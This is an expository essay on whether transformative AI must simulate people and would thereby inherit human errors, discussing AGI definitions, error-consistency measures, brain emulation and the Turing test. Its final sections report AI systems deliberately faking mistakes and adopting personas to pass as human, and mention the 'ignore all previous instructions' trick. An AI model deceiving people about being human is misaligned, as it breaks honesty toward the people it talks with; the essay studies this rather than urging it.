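# Must transformative AI simulate people to do every human job, and would it then make human mistakes?

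## The two steps of the argument, and three ways to be like a person

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which explained which developments in AI mattered most to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The definition is based on a system's effects and leaves open how the system works inside.

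Some people assume that a transformative AI able to do every job people now do would have to simulate human beings, and they conclude that it would make human mistakes. On this view, a machine bookkeeper would transpose digits, and a machine doctor would settle on the first diagnosis that fits. Whether they are right matters because employers, hospitals and courts have built their safeguards around human error, and those safeguards may do little against other kinds of error.

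Written out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs:

1. An AI that does all human jobs must simulate human beings.
2. An AI that simulates human beings makes the errors human beings make.
3. Therefore an AI that does all human jobs will make the errors human beings make.

Premise 1 is the necessity claim, and premise 2 is the inheritance claim. The conclusion follows if "simulate" means the same thing in both premises, but in ordinary use the word can mean at least three things.

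### Three meanings of "simulate"

A system emulates a person if it copies the mechanism that produces the person's behaviour, as a neuron-by-neuron computer model of a brain would. A system imitates people if it learns to produce the outputs they produce, by whatever inner process. For example, a program imitates a human writer when it continues a sentence the way the writer would. People sometimes say "simulate" when they mean only task performance, which is getting the result the job calls for, however the system reaches it. A pocket calculator, for example, does a clerk's sums but resembles the clerk only in its answers.

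The inheritance claim is strongest for emulation. If human misjudgements come from the way the brain works, then a faithful copy of a brain, given the same inputs, will misjudge in the same places. The claim is also plausible for imitation. A system that learns by matching what people write will match it better if it reproduces their mistakes, but how many it ends up with depends on whose writing it learned from, how closely it matches that writing, and what training came afterwards. The claim has very little support for task performance, because nothing about getting the right answer pushes a system towards human mistakes. Some overlap may remain because certain problems are hard for everybody, or because the people who decided what counts as success made a mistake that the system then learned.

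By contrast, the necessity claim is trivially true if simulating people means only performing their tasks, since an AI that does every human job gets the results those jobs require. If it means emulating people, the necessity claim says that no other mechanism could do the work, which is a large and contestable claim about engineering. Someone who accepts the necessity claim in the task-performance sense and the inheritance claim in the emulation sense has two believable premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "simulate" in different senses. The argument is strongest on the imitation reading, where both premises are somewhat plausible.

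Researchers trying to build general AI have mostly avoided the strong reading. Laird, Wray and colleagues, in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, summarised a 2008 workshop and distinguished two kinds of claim about a design. A sufficiency claim is that the design can achieve some ability, and a necessity claim is that only that design can. They found that nearly all claims in the field are sufficiency claims. Their example of an exception is the hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, that general intelligence requires a system that manipulates symbols. Even that hypothesis does not require a copy of a person. Laird and colleagues added that many practitioners believe human-level intelligence does not need "an exact reimplementation of the human mind and/or brain".

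The necessity claim has defenders. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that only emulating the human mind would yield general AI. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) makes the milder claim that a general AI should be able to replicate human mental processes. But even this paper makes an exception where copying people would conflict with the AI's job. People can change their primary goal, but according to the paper, an AI that exists to carry out tasks for people should not be able to.

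The assumption probably owes more to history than to any explicit argument. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) trace the aim of replicating human intelligence from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 through Newell and Simon's 1961 report on their General Problem Solver, whose title calls it "a program that simulates human thought". They cite Nils Nilsson's 2006 description of the goal of AI as perhaps the most explicit statement of this aim. Nilsson's goal was machines that can do every job people are paid to do. But a machine could do all those jobs while thinking in a thoroughly unhuman way, so treating his goal as replication takes the necessity claim for granted. Dietrich and colleagues themselves write that nobody knows how human-like a system has to be to have general intelligence.

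### What counts as transformative, and what counts as general

The argument needs a further premise to move from "an AI that does all human jobs" to "transformative AI", namely that transformative AI will do all human jobs. Karnofsky's definition does not include this premise. Because the comparison with the industrial revolution leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which an AI is transformative if it meets any one of several conditions. It might do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to transform society. It might perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages. Or it might itself be the transforming technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons could be. Only the condition about jobs and wages comes close to describing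 an AI that does all human jobs, and it requires only a majority of jobs or wages.

Karnofsky stated explicitly that an AI could qualify as transformative while lacking many abilities people have, because its impact might come from a few domains in which it does better than people. An AI that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could be enough. If so, the two-step argument would leave out some transformative systems even if both premises are true. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition without knowing the organisation's work misunderstood it.

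A neighbouring term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), comes closer to "all human jobs", and its definitions differ on how much human cognition matters. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter purely by task performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI experts have used an even broader definition, which AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, quotes on a page it updated in 2022: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror. A sensible version of the necessity claim also has to set aside jobs that consist partly in being a person, since no amount of skill is enough to do all of such a job. Otherwise the claim would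 be true merely because of how those jobs are defined.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a good one should focus on capabilities, not processes, so an AGI need not think or understand as people do. One of their reasons bears directly on the necessity claim. A 1997 definition had required AGI to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. The success of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, suggested to them that brain-like processes are not inherently necessary, since transformers perform well without learning in a human-like way.

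Their scheme still measures systems against people. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can hold a level narrowly, on one task, or generally, across most non-physical tasks. Deep Blue, the chess computer, is rated Exceptional and narrow. A system's level depends only on how its results compare with people's, whether or not it got them the way people do.

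*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the capabilities-only stance amounts to a principled reason for not answering whether AGI needs human-like processes, and that it relies on an idea of what is "useful" without specifying for whom. The objection is partly fair. Defining AGI so that inner workings do not count cannot refute the necessity claim, because human-like workings might still be the only ones that deliver the performance. But the definition does make the claim an empirical one, which we can settle by looking at how successful systems work.

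Other researchers give human cognition a larger role. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that machines that truly learn like people would need ingredients the neural networks of the time lacked, including causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and the ability to build new concepts out of old parts and to get better at learning itself. Lake and colleagues thought engineers should find out how people learn rich concepts from very little data. They limited their case to AI that draws on human cognition and called work that ignores it "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach", so they were not making the necessity claim. They also noted in passing a well-known textbook remark that artificial flight succeeded once engineers stopped imitating birds. They argued for studying people because people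 were then better than machines at many hard problems, and that reason weakens as machines catch up.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go furthest in building human psychology into the definition. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of statistics on mental tests, and give equal weight to ten areas such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. OpenAI has since released newer models, but GPT-5's profile is still instructive because it earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination one would not find in a healthy adult. They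 also wanted to test whether a system has the underlying abilities people have, without giving it credit for working around a missing one. They describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so their definition does not directly address which jobs an AI could do.

Even this definition requires human abilities but not human errors. Hendrycks and colleagues give credit for retrieving facts without making them up, so a system would gain nothing by confabulating as often as people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind framework, also lists ten human faculties. Burnell and colleagues state that they care what a system accomplishes, not how, and think some aspects of human cognition will probably prove irrelevant to machines. Matching human reaction times and error rates is not a proper test for human-level AI, although,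 as Laird and colleagues point out, it is one in cognitive modelling, where researchers build programs in order to understand people.

### How a language model comes about

Much of the evidence on imitation concerns language models, which developers train in two stages. They first collect an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and split it into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. A neural network predicts each token from the ones before it by assigning a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next tokens more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the manner of whoever might have written it. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as if continuing an exam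 paper. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning system. Developers train it on examples of good answers, reward it for replies that human raters prefer, and, where a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, reward it when its reasoning ends in a correct answer. The base model is an imitator. Rewards for checked results push it towards task performance. Rewards from raters fall between imitation and task performance, because a rater who shares a common misconception will reward the model for repeating it.

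### Shared, individual and machine-specific errors

"Human error" also needs a more precise definition. When comparing people with AI systems, who else makes the same mistake matters more than Turing's 1950 distinction between faults in the machinery and wrong conclusions. A shared error is one that most members of a group make on the same item. An individual error varies from person to person, or from one attempt to the next. A machine-specific error is one that an AI system makes and competent people do not.

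The difference determines which human errors an imitator learns. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people name Sydney as the capital of Australia (it is Canberra). An AI that has learned to give the most common human answer will also be wrong, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident. Now suppose that the same 100 people add up a long column of figures, and 30 of them each make a different mistake. The correct answer is then the most common, with 70 votes against 1 for each wrong answer. An imitator that always gives the most common answer will get the sum right, and so do better than the average person it learned from. An imitator trained on the same data that instead draws its answers at random, in the proportions in which people give them, will be wrong 30% of the time.

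Machines have a counterpart to individual errors. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when given the same task several times, especially if the task has many steps. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence about what kind of error a system has made. Identifying the kind requires many items, and preferably repeated attempts at each.

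### Measuring whether two judges fail on the same items

Two judges can be equally accurate and still go wrong in entirely different places, so accuracy alone cannot test the inheritance claim. Error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and two colleagues introduced in 2020, is the usual remedy. It counts how often two decision-makers are both right or both wrong on the same item, and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies would produce by chance:

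$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Two judges "agree" here when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. If the judges have accuracies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is $p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$.

If two judges are each right 80% of the time, by chance they will both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80% of items, then κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. Out of 100 items, they are both wrong on 10, where chance would give 4. κ would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same 20 items, 0 if knowing where one judge failed didn't help predict where the other did, and −0.25 if their errors never coincided.

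For a very capable AI, κ can be low even if a person makes all the same errors the AI does. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, and the person fails on every item the AI fails on. They agree on 85% of items, against the 77% expected if their errors were independent, so κ is only about 0.35. A low κ between judges of unequal accuracy may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy, and is little evidence of whether the better judge makes errors the other doesn't.

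In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied error consistency to naming the object in a picture, a task on which machines have long matched people. Neither people nor machines make enough mistakes on clear pictures to compare, so the researchers used an existing set of images made harder to recognise by blur, noise, loss of contrast and other distortions, with answers from four people under each condition. Each picture belonged to one of 16 categories. The researchers sorted the conditions by how much accuracy people had lost, excluded those in which people were guessing, and compared the human answers with those of 31 image-recognition models.

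When people misread distorted pictures, their errors matched other people's more closely than almost any model's. This gap appeared even under mild distortion, when most of the picture was still available to the models. High accuracy did not close the gap. Vision transformers were often at least as accurate as the other types of model, but their errors under mild distortion were the least human-like.

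The models' errors still overlapped somewhat with people's. Xu and colleagues suggest that under mild distortion, errors depend more on the picture than on the viewer. A blurred outline can mislead several people into choosing the same wrong label, and in some cases it misled the models in the same way. As the distortion grew heavier, people's errors depended more on the individual, and people agreed less with one another. None of these models copies a brain, and some errors coincide because the item is misleading, so a κ above zero doesn't prove that a machine has inherited anything from people.

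The models that had learned from pictures together with text made the most consistently human-like errors across both ranges of difficulty. The researchers think that knowledge from language may steer such models towards the confusions people have, though they could not separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training. If they are right, learning from human language brings some human error with it even in a visual task, which is roughly what the inheritance claim predicts for imitation. The study had only four people per condition and used image models such as CLIP and BLIP, which are much simpler than the chatbots of 2026. It is good evidence that equal accuracy can hide different errors, but it does not show how today's general systems err.

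### When one worker checks another

Overlap in errors matters most where one worker checks another's output, as in auditing or code review. Suppose two workers each err on 5% of items, the second works out every item afresh, and a mistake gets through only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of items, so 25 mistakes get through in 10,000 invoices. If their errors are identical, the check catches no mistakes and both are wrong on 5% of items, or 500 invoices.

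Real pairs of workers fall between these extremes. When both have the same error rate *e*, the share of items on which both are wrong is *e*² + κ*e*(1 − *e*). At 5% error, even a modest-looking κ of 0.375 gives about 2%, or 203 of the 10,000 invoices, which is about eight times as many as if their errors were independent. Human-like errors are therefore less reassuring than people commonly assume. They may be easier to foresee, but a human checker is also more likely to miss them. A machine whose errors were wholly unlike ours would work better with a person than its accuracy alone suggests.

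When two workers are both wrong, their answers may still differ, and comparing them then exposes the problem. Xu and colleagues measured separately whether wrong answers matched. For pictures with very low contrast, people and models largely agreed on which ones were too faint to recognise but tended to guess different objects. A checker who compares answers will miss the error when a false lead takes both workers to the same wrong answer.

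A second AI doesn't guarantee independence either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined recordings of two leading models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, playing unfamiliar puzzle games. It found that some kinds of failure were specific to one model and others were common to both.

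## Brain emulation, and the argument that nothing less will do

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued for the emulation version of the necessity claim in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and also applies it to language models such as ChatGPT.

### The argument from complex systems

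Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument from the text of the book. Its main steps are:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
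5. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

In a complex system, in the technical sense used here, averaging over space and time loses information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith think an approximate model would fail too, because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". For example, if an error of one part in a million doubles every second, after 20 seconds it is about as large as the quantity being predicted.

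Rapaport objects mainly to premise 4, because showing that no known mathematics can model the brain doesn't show that no mathematics ever could. Alan Turing did prove an impossibility of this stronger kind. He showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this proof as an example of what they mean by impossibility, but they offer no such proof about brains. They survey existing methods, find them all inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary breakthrough. In the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith said that the breakthrough would require a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Rapaport answers that our distant ancestors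 could not have imagined calculus either.

That objection still leaves a serious practical obstacle, since an undiscovered method might take centuries to find. Rapaport's other reply, that a perfect model may be unnecessary, is stronger. People get by in a complex world with rough and partial knowledge, so it is unclear why a machine would need more. Leaving things out can even help, as a balloonist flies better by ignoring the individual atoms of gas. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport would compare the cars with human drivers and count serious accidents, even if the cars had some new kinds of accident.

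Building something that works as well as a brain is also different from predicting one particular brain. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in a given town three weeks from now, but it can generate realistic weather. In the same way, a model of an accountant could keep good books without predicting exactly what the original accountant would have typed at a given moment. Rapaport similarly says that a general AI only has to fall within the range of human intelligence and need not match any specific person.

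Premise 1, the necessity claim, has the least support. Rapaport compares it to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. He also points out that the book defines emulation as imitating the behaviour of one thing by means of another. Premise 1 is easier to believe under that definition, but imitating behaviour doesn't require a model of the brain's inner workings, so the brain's complexity no longer matters. The argument works only if "emulate" means modelling those inner workings, and in that sense premise 1 has become less plausible since 2022. At the time, Smith told the University at Buffalo that the language model GPT-3 made so many embarrassing errors that its successes came to look like "clever parlor tricks". GPT-3's successors are far more capable, though they don't copy a brain either.

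Fjelland (2024), in *Computers Will Not Acquire General Intelligence, but May Still Rule the World*, accepts the argument that neither general AI nor brain emulation is possible, but not its reassuring title. He notes that we cannot mathematically model even a very primitive single-celled organism, in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. He thinks machines could still do great harm through their effects on people. If those effects were large enough, such machines would still count as transformative AI.

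Landgrebe and Smith's full argument therefore doesn't support the expectation that AI will make human mistakes. If all five steps hold, there will be no general AI, and so none that transposes digits or jumps to conclusions. To argue from premise 1 that AI will make human mistakes, one has to reject premise 4 and hold that a good enough copy of a brain is possible.

### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

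According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now expect that a human brain will eventually be emulated, though this is "likely a few decades away".

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the standard plan in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which has three stages:

- **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
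- **Reconstruct.** Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Human proofreaders correct the tracing. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
- **Simulate.** A computer runs equations for every neuron and synapse, and connects the simulated brain to a real or virtual body.

One of the simplest equations in use treats a neuron as a leaky container of electric charge:

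$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to its resting level. When *V* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. More realistic models track the separate flows of sodium and potassium, or divide the neuron into several compartments, but they require much more computation.

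Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that researchers must also record activity in living brains, because a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another. In the worm *C. elegans*, experimenters measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and the flow often differed from what the wiring suggested.

An emulation of a person differs from an imitation in what it can remember. If developers trained a language model on someone's diary and asked it about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. It should also misremember whatever the diarist misremembered.

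### How far the work has got

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain faithfully. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the position in late 2025, which looks like this for four of the species they cover:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All | About half | Crawl and respond to simple stimuli |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands | Predict activity behind feeding and grooming |
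| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, mostly unproofread | About 1 million | Cover pieces of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unproofread | About 100 with a single probe | Run at full scale with estimated wiring |

A map of an animal's neural wiring may not be enough to emulate the animal. Researchers published such a map, called a connectome, for the worm C. elegans in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a digital version of the worm since 2011. The digital worm can crawl, but it doesn't yet learn, or navigate by smell and temperature, the way a real one does.

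The largest human brain sample mapped in enough detail to show synapses is a cubic millimetre of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Its images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Software found about 16,000 cells, but the original release included only 104 that people had fully checked, which took more than three and a half hours per cell. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill at least 2 zettabytes, about an eighth of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025, although new compression methods could cut that by a factor of 128.

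The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project, projects that the price will approach $1 per neuron by 2030, so a human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion. But mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of small animals. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse connectome. Newer software may make that figure obsolete. One system reportedly raised proofreading speed 84-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

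How much computing power a human emulation needs depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, which is more than a thousand times the lowest estimate. The highest estimate would require a computer several hundred billion times faster.

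One team has run a network of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain, so simulating an eight-hour working day would have taken three weeks or more. The network was the size of a human brain, but it wasn't a copy of any person's brain, because the team estimated the wiring from medical scans that show blocks of tissue 3 millimetres across.

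Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the computing needs of two more modest designs and found that a very large AI cluster could probably run either at human scale. But neither design includes the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories, so an emulated office worker of this kind could not remember on Tuesday what a client had said on Monday.

For now, a lack of data is a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. The project's summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could be built within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. Recordings of activity in larger brains may always be incomplete, because light scatters in brain tissue and electrodes reach few cells. Researchers would then have to infer much of how a human brain behaves from its structure, using rules learned from small animals.

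### An economy of emulated workers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might happen if emulation succeeded. An "em" is his term for an emulation of a particular person, with that person's skills, memories and personality. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before any other kind of AI can match people in all areas, and that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it well enough to redesign it. Both assumptions matter for the inheritance claim, because engineers who understood the brain could try to remove its faults.

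In Hanson's economy, scanning and training the first copy is expensive, but each further copy needs only more hardware. Employers therefore copy the best workers, and most ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. Competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running an em. Many ems run far faster than a human brain. For short tasks, an em can split off a temporary copy, which does the work and then retires or ends. Hanson calls this copy a "spur".

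AI has developed in a different order from the one Hanson assumed, so his book is less convincing as a forecast than it was in 2016. It is still the most detailed picture of a world in which simulated people hold all the jobs. In that world, both premises of the two-step argument look true, but employers still have many ways to change which errors reach customers.

### One emulated accountant

Consider an accountant who agrees to have her brain scanned after her death. Assume that the emulation works and can form new memories.

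Her copies inherit her gaps in knowledge and her biases. If she misunderstood a rule about leases, every copy does too, and none of them knows about tax laws passed after her last working day. If she tended to approve figures without much checking when they looked like last year's, her copies will too. They can take courses and read new rules as she could, but somebody first has to notice what they are missing.

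Other errors depend on her condition at the time, and an employer can reduce them. Suppose her firm saves the emulation's state on a morning when it is rested and alert. The firm can start each job from that saved state and stop the copy before it tires, which removes most mistakes due to fatigue. But each new copy knows nothing of what the last one learned, so it may misunderstand the client more often.

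The firm could also test 1,000 accountants and copy only the best, whose error rate could be well below the profession's average. Some of the top score will be luck, so the firm should retest the top scorers. Selection will not remove a misconception that the examiners share, and may even favour candidates who have it.

Repeating the work removes individual errors but not shared ones. Say the accountant handles 10,000 invoices, and 100 of them involve the lease rule she misunderstands. She gets all 100 wrong. On each of the other 9,900 she has a 2% chance of a random slip, which adds about 198 errors, for a total of 298. Now let three copies process every invoice and accept the majority answer. If their slips are independent, the chance that at least two of them slip on the same invoice is

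$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012$$

or about 12 invoices out of 9,900. Often the two wrong answers will differ, and the disagreement will alert the firm. The 100 lease errors remain, and on those all three copies agree. Adding more copies would bring the total closer to 100 but never below it.

The calculation assumes that the slips are independent, but copies may not slip independently. If three copies start from the same saved state, receive the same invoices in the same order, and run on software with no randomness, they will transpose the same two digits on the same invoice. The vote then catches no errors, and the total goes back to 298. To make the slips independent, the firm has to vary something, such as the order of the invoices, the morning on which it saved each copy, or the random noise in the simulation. Only a different accountant, with different gaps, would help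 with the leases.

The copying process would also introduce errors that the accountant never made. Tracing software sometimes splits one neuron into two or merges two into one. Some researchers want to avoid this by giving each neuron a molecular barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that under one such scheme, about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, although their positions would help to tell many of them apart. Electron microscopes also reveal little about the brain's chemistry, and most current models leave out the chemicals that regulate mood and alertness. Nobody knows how such faults would affect the copy's work. They might do nothing, or they might cause machine-specific errors that resemble the effects of a mild brain injury, such as an otherwise competent accountant being unable to cope with one kind of table.

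A firm could look for such damage by comparing errors. Before her death, the accountant processes the same 1,000 invoices twice, a few months apart. Her two attempts will not match exactly, and their error consistency measures how closely she agrees with herself. The emulation then processes the same invoices. If it agrees with her about as closely as she agreed with herself, the copying has probably done little harm to her bookkeeping. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a similar standard for brain activity: an emulation may differ from the original by as much as the brain's own responses vary between repeated trials.

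Even perfect copies of a person would change how errors spread across clients, as with a fleet of identical self-driving cars. If 20 of a firm's 1,000 accountants misread a new rule, about 2% of its clients get a wrong tax return, and a colleague may well spot the mistake. If all 1,000 are copies of one person, a misreading affects every client, and no colleague reads the rule differently.

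## The Turing test: a task that calls for human mistakes

An emulated accountant couldn't help repeating her old mistakes. A machine can also make human mistakes on purpose, and it may have to do so to pass the Turing test. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the test as the "imitation game".

### The game and the wrong sum

In Turing's original game, an interrogator alone in a room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when the man played. In the version most researchers use today, a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

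In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764, and the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the difference, but 105621 is what you get if you forget to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds.

Turing considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could expose one by setting it arithmetic problems. He replied that a machine programmed for the game wouldn't try to get the sums right but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", including pauses and spelling mistakes. The paper associates intelligence in Turing's sense with normal human behaviour,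 which includes imperfect spelling, and treats perfect spelling as exceptional.

Turing saw that this made the game hard on machines. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and lose the game for that reason. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. He took passing as good evidence of intelligence without requiring every intelligent machine to pass, so his argument here does not support the necessity claim.

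### Two kinds of machine error

Turing thought that people who said machines cannot make mistakes were confusing two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine do something its designers did not intend. Philosophers usually discuss idealised machines, which by definition have no such faults and so can never make a mistake in this sense. An error of conclusion can occur only when the machine's output means something. A machine in perfect working order can make this kind of error, for example by typing a false equation.

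Turing's main example is scientific induction, which means drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Any method of induction will sometimes give false results. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions English children, who hear only English around them and decide that everybody speaks it and that learning French is silly. A machine with the same evidence could draw the same conclusion even if all its parts worked correctly.

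The deliberate wrong sum fits awkwardly into this scheme. By Turing's definition it is an error of conclusion, since the machine has typed something false, but the machine may have had the right total. To judge the inheritance claim, we also need to know whether the machine could have given the right answer, and Turing's two categories don't cover that.

### Language models take the test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with nearly 500 people. In the main experiments, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was human. The software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that fast replies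 would not reveal that it was an AI.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and details of the experiment. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like a young, rather introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The figures below show how often interrogators picked the AI as the human, where guessing would give 50%.

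| AI system | Instructions | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats. Because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, Jones and Bergen used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human in 59% of games. LLaMa's rate was again 56%, and ELIZA's fell to 17%.

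These results are for a persona that the researchers chose after trying five prompts on seven models, while the human witnesses had no coaching. The researchers suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

### What gave people away as people

Interrogators rarely set the kind of problem Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed. They were right most often when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics helped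 or whether better interrogators happened to use them.

In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a human would. The experiment only partly supports this. The persona changed the model's tone, vocabulary and apparent personality together, and no version of the prompt changed only the mistakes. Interrogators who chose a witness as the human because it had made an error or didn't know something were also right more often than those who gave most other reasons. Ignorance was therefore still a fairly good sign of a real person, which suggests that the models weren't showing enough of it.

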